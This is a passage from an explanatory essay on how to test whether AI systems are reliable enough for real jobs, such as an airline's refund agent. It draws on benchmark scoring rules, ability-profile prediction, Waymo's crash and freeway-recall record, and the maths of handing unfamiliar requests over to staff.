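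A strict scoring rule can lower results even on ordinary documents. In GDP.pdf, models answer professional questions using evidence scattered through 100 PDFs totaling 4,592 pages (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%. A model can meet most of the criteria and still score low under this rule. If a task had ten criteria and a model had an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it would pass the task only about 35% of the time.

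| Test | What counts as a success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, updated results | An expert prefers the model's work or calls it a tie | About 74% of comparisons |
| Epoch AI's own work, October 2026 | The work meets an item on the employee rubric | 65% of items |
| GDP.pdf, September 2026 | The answer meets every criterion for the task | 33.2% of tasks |
| Remote Labor Index, October 2025 | A reasonable client would accept the project | 2.5% of projects |

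An employer should look at the middle column before the last one. A preference test is quite informative for a marketing team that wants a first draft someone will rewrite. But if a company plans to send the work straight to a client, only the share of work that needs no correction matters, and a 65% pass rate on rubric items is a very poor guide to that share.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

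*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method between relying on one general score and testing every job from scratch. The method describes each task by the abilities it requires and each model by the abilities it has, then uses both descriptions to predict whether the model will succeed.

They wrote 18 scales for rating the demands of a task. Some cover types of reasoning, such as logical or spatial reasoning. Others cover knowledge of particular fields, or features such as how unusual the task is and how easily someone could guess the answer. A language model reads each task and rates it on every scale, starting from zero for no demand. A question about the capital of France needs a little common knowledge and almost no reasoning, whereas a proof in an obscure branch of algebra would rate highly on both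 reasoning and specialist knowledge.

A model's success rate falls as the demand on a scale rises, and its ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Measuring this on each scale gives a profile instead of a single number. To predict results on individual tasks, a separate program learns from the ratings of past tasks and the model's successes and failures on them. It then uses a new task's ratings to estimate the chance that the model will succeed.

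The refund agent shows why a profile of abilities might predict performance better than an average score. A routine refund requires careful reading and simple arithmetic, but a case that falls between two rules also requires the agent to recognise that it doesn't know the answer and should ask. A model that has a strong average but judges the limits of its knowledge poorly would do well on the routine refunds and badly on the unclear ones, and the airline could see this weakness in the model's profile before running any tests.

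Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 language models and 63 kinds of task. To see whether it worked on tasks unlike those the program had learned from, they held back whole tasks, and in a further test whole benchmarks, and predicted the results. The predictions based on demands were better than those from programs that used only the text of the questions, and the advantage was greatest on the unfamiliar tasks.

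This is the best support in the debate for a limited kind of generality. Once the researchers knew what the tasks had in common, results on one set helped them predict success on another, which would not have happened if every job needed its own test.

But the unfamiliar tasks were still benchmark questions with gradable answers, and success at work can depend on demands that the scales leave out, such as remembering a colleague's preferences for a month. Vague jobs are also hard to rate in advance. Much of the difficulty in Epoch AI's research tasks was in noticing what they required, and Astra would have needed to identify its own setup as a possible cause when 22% of its runs came back empty. A tougher test of the method would be to rate those 11 tasks beforehand and predict which rubric items each model would miss.

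Even good predictions would not remove the need for a reliability test. A prediction that is off by two percentage points is excellent for most purposes, but for the airline it could be the difference between one wrong refund in 100 and three.

### Choosing a model and trusting it with a job

General scores are a reasonably good guide to which models employers should try first. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, adds some evidence to Epoch AI's results. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy, since AI's effects are so uneven. They worked with 14 data suppliers to make 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two leaders on Epoch AI's index, came first on GDPx.

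The same model did poorly on the software engineering tasks, so the overall ranking was a bad guide for choosing a model to write software. A narrower score can help. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's general index, but Lee found that it trailed by 164 to 167 on the version limited to software engineering. A software company that relied on the general index would have tried the models in the wrong order, though with gaps this small it should have tried both.

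An index can rank models, but it doesn't show whether any of them is good enough for a particular job. How capable a model must be also differs between jobs. On the same day, and with the same index score, Fable 5.1 was good enough for Epoch AI's basic charts but not for its more complex graphics.

An employer can learn how general scores relate to performance on a particular job by testing several models on it. Suppose an airline tries three refund agents built on models that score 155, 162 and 169 on Epoch AI's index, and they get 4%, 2% and 1% of refunds wrong. The error rate halves every seven points, so the airline could expect a rate of 0.1% at a score of about 192. If scores keep rising by 19 points a year, a model with that score should be released a little over a year after the third one.

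The forecast could easily be wrong. For example, the last 1% of errors might come from a contradiction in the airline's own rules, which no improvement in the model would fix. But the airline could still use the forecast to decide whether to wait or hire more clerks, and it could make the forecast only because it had already measured how often each model got refunds wrong.

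## Whether reliability survives a change in the task's boundaries

An airline that has tested its refund agent only on direct bookings may later want it to handle bookings made through travel agencies. The agent's work can also change without the airline choosing to change it, if customers start sending requests that nobody thought to test.

Driverless cars provide the best evidence on whether a good test result carries over to new conditions. A company that runs them has to state where and under what conditions they may drive. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has widened those conditions several times and publishes its mileage.

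### The operational design domain

Engineers call these conditions the car's operational design domain. They may cover particular streets, types of road or kinds of weather, much as the airline's rules cover languages and types of booking. SAE International, an engineering standards body, rates a car as Level 4 if it can do all the driving inside its domain without human supervision. A Level 5 car would need no such limits, but none exists yet, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers.

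Before a company can offer driverless rides in California, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles requires at least 50,000 miles of testing with a human driver on board, throughout the domain where the cars will operate. That is enough to find out whether a car can handle the streets, but it shows very little about how often the car will have injury crashes. A car that drove 50,000 miles without one could still have a true rate as high as 60 per million miles, at 95% confidence, compared with about four for human drivers in Waymo's cities.

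### Waymo's record on city streets

In the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving. They drew Waymo's crashes from those it has to report to the federal government. They calculated the human crash rate by dividing the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles driven on similar roads in the same areas. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, and raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report.

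Waymo has since applied this method to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. Its cars had about 180 crashes that injured someone, and human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the numbers were 3 and 58. If the human rate is right, the 95% interval for the reduction in these serious crashes is about 85% to 99%, even with only three of them.

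| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less from city to city than the human rate does, which suggests that its performance carries over fairly well between cities. Atlanta is the newest of the five, and Waymo (2026) first included it in an analysis that ran through March. By June, Waymo's cars had been in about 7 injury crashes there, while human drivers would have been expected to have 56 over the same distance. None of the Atlanta crashes caused a serious injury, but this proves little, because human drivers would have been expected to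 have only about two serious-injury crashes over that distance and would have had none about 15% of the time by chance.

The advantage also depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, and 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93. Its advantage was smaller in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169, largely because other drivers run into its cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that another vehicle had hit a Waymo from behind in 48 of them.

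None of these cities gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways, so it covers only part of what human drivers do.

### Criticism of the comparison

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, which defends the company, concedes that some of the analyses had been done only by Waymo's researchers. An independent study, *Rise of the machines*, followed in July 2026 as an IIHS preprint. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the report of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68% below the human rate (95% interval 60% to 75%).

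The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, which Waymo had just entered, its crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate. That result came from two crashes, and Waymo's later figures for Austin look much better. A company that has just widened its domain usually has too little evidence to know whether the change was safe.

In San Francisco, Waymo's estimated safety advantage depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues put the human rate there at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of the human rate Waymo uses. The allowance for unreported crashes explains a small part of the gap. Most of the rest is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the dense neighbourhoods where its cars drive, while IIHS used the whole urban area. Dense streets do have more crashes, so some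 adjustment is fair. Waymo's current rate in San Francisco would still be about 47% lower than the IIHS human rate, well short of the 90% reduction measured against Waymo's benchmark.

Teoh and colleagues also point out that 31 of the 64 cars had nobody in them, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Phil Koopman, who researches driverless car safety, thinks the right comparison is with a "careful and competent" driver, according to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*. The airline has the same problem when it uses its staff as the standard, because they may be bad at the job.

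Deaths are still too rare for a reliable comparison between Waymo and human drivers. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have been in only about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Other companies don't publish their mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), so no one can extend the comparison to them.

I think the criticisms make the size of Waymo's advantage uncertain without casting much doubt on its existence.

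### What happened on freeways

Waymo's move onto freeways went worse than its move into new cities. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety regulator, reports that in April 2026 six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Some cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

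The problem came back, and Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, but a few days later three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed. California banned Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, and Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. It had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

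The last of these incidents would not have appeared in crash rates. Waymo told Newsweek that it involved no injuries or collision (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The airline could likewise miss failures if it counted only the wrong refunds that were issued and not the attempts that the payment system blocked.

A domain defined by streets and weather can still contain situations that the tests missed, and some failures happened on ordinary streets. A recall in December 2025 concerned cars that stopped for a school bus but moved off before the bus had finished its stop. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars in November 2026, partly because some hadn't stayed stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

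### Changing a language model's task

Older studies found that small changes in wording could worsen language models' performance. In one study that Raj and colleagues cite, changing a single character could reduce a model's accuracy on mathematics problems by more than 5%. Newer models are less sensitive to such changes. Rewording harmed performance only modestly in the Princeton tests, and the best models in *Humanity's First Exam* usually answered every variant of a question correctly.

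Raj and colleagues found that agents that coped with reworded requests were systematically brittle when changes to their environment altered the structure of the task. In one such change, the agent had to fetch the description of a software bug from an issue-tracking service instead of being given it. In another, the testers renamed variables and functions throughout the program. The bug to fix was the same each time. If the airline moved its fare rules from the agent's instructions to a separate database, it would be wise to test the agent again.

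A benchmark can also change when new items are added. Raj and colleagues report that by February 2026 leading models solved about 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, but only 36% in SWE-bench-Live, a version that its makers keep updating. The models may have trained on the old bugs, but the new ones may also be harder. The harness matters too. Changing it raised one model's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%.

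A tester could separate the first two causes by adding a model whose training ended before either set of bugs appeared. Suppose that model drops from 40% on the old set to 30% on the new one, while a recent model drops from 77% to 50%. The new bugs would probably be harder, but that would explain only about 10 of the recent model's 27 lost points. The February figures predate the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models, so the gap may be smaller now.

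A task can also change during a conversation, because people often give the details of a request a few at a time. Research that Raj and colleagues review found that agents often contradict themselves from one message to the next, particularly in long conversations or when a request leaves things out. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket and the refund agent offers travel credit. Three messages later, she mentions that the airline has already cancelled the flight, which entitles her to cash. The agent may stick to its first answer, even if it would have answered correctly had she included everything in one message.

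An airline can measure whether a model's reliability survives a change in the task's boundaries by presenting the same cases both complete in one message and spread over several. The newest models' scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* can't replace this test, because each of its questions requires a single answer.

### Noticing the boundary and handing over

If an agent recognised every request outside its tested conditions, it could pass those requests to staff, and its test result would remain valid for the rest. Some conditions are easy to check with an ordinary program, such as whether a customer booked through a travel agency or whether a refund exceeds $1,000. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, including when to stop and ask for help, while trusting it no more than unknown software. Separate controls that the agent can't override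 should enforce the limits.

Other cases are hard to define in advance. A monitor can compare incoming requests with the tested ones and raise an alarm when they start to differ, or the agent can report low confidence. How well this has to work depends on how many requests fall outside the boundary. Let *q* be that share, *d* the proportion of them that the agent hands over, *a* its error rate inside the boundary and *b* its error rate outside. If staff make no mistakes, then

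overall error rate = (1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × (1 − *d*) × *b*

The table assumes that the agent gets 1% of requests wrong inside the boundary and 50% wrong outside it.

| Share of requests outside | Hands over none of them | Hands over 90% | Hands over 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 10.8% | 1.8% | 0.9% |

An agent that catches 90% of unfamiliar requests does nearly as well on an ordinary day as one that catches 99%, but it makes twice as many mistakes as the other agent on a stormy day, when a fifth of requests are unfamiliar. This calculation leaves out unnecessary referrals, which would become more common if the airline made the agent more cautious.

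An agent also has to respond correctly to the problems it notices. In April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, but it slowed down and drove on instead of stopping. Waymo changed its maps and weather controls the same day to keep cars away from such roads, which narrowed the domain in which they operate.

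Waymo's cars can also request advice from a person in unusual situations, which the company calls remote assistance. Teoh and colleagues note that the federal crash data don't distinguish such advice from driving a car by remote control, so outsiders can't use the data to find out how much the cars depend on human help.

The evidence for language models is mixed. The Princeton study found that newer agents were better at telling their successes from their failures in customer service, but not on more open-ended tasks. The agents reported their confidence only after finishing a task, when they may already have issued a refund.

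### General ability or a boundary that moves in steps

Waymo's trouble on freeways supports the view that a system's reliability on a bounded task is brittle unless the system also has general ability. A person who sees an unfamiliar arrangement of cones understands that workers may be behind them. Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after three rounds of changes, and no set of examples could include every way of closing a road. Chollet makes this argument about situations that designers didn't foresee, and it seems right here.

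Waymo's record in new cities supports the other view, that a company can move the boundary in steps and collect new evidence each time. Its injury rate stayed low in Atlanta. When a step failed, the company and its regulators could reverse it, and the cars kept driving on city streets, where the evidence was good. California's ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

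But with this method, much of the evidence about a new domain arrives only after the cars are driving there. Waymo would need to drive almost 14 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate of such crashes there is below the human rate. Evidence from elsewhere can shorten the wait. California requires a million test miles before a company can deploy driverless trucks, but up to 400,000 of them can come from other places with comparable conditions, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

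Someone then has to judge which conditions are comparable. For Waymo's cars, two cities turned out to be more alike than a city street and a freeway under repair. A system with more general ability should be able to handle larger changes in conditions safely, but someone still has to check each change. Airline pilots have plenty of general ability, but they still have to train and pass a test before they fly a different type of airliner.

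The airline should therefore test its agent separately on travel-agency bookings, ideally while staff still make the decisions. If these bookings make up 5% of requests and the agent gets a fifth of them wrong, a random sample of 300 requests of all kinds would contain about six failures instead of the usual three, a difference that could easily be chance. A sample of 300 travel-agency bookings would contain about 60 failures.
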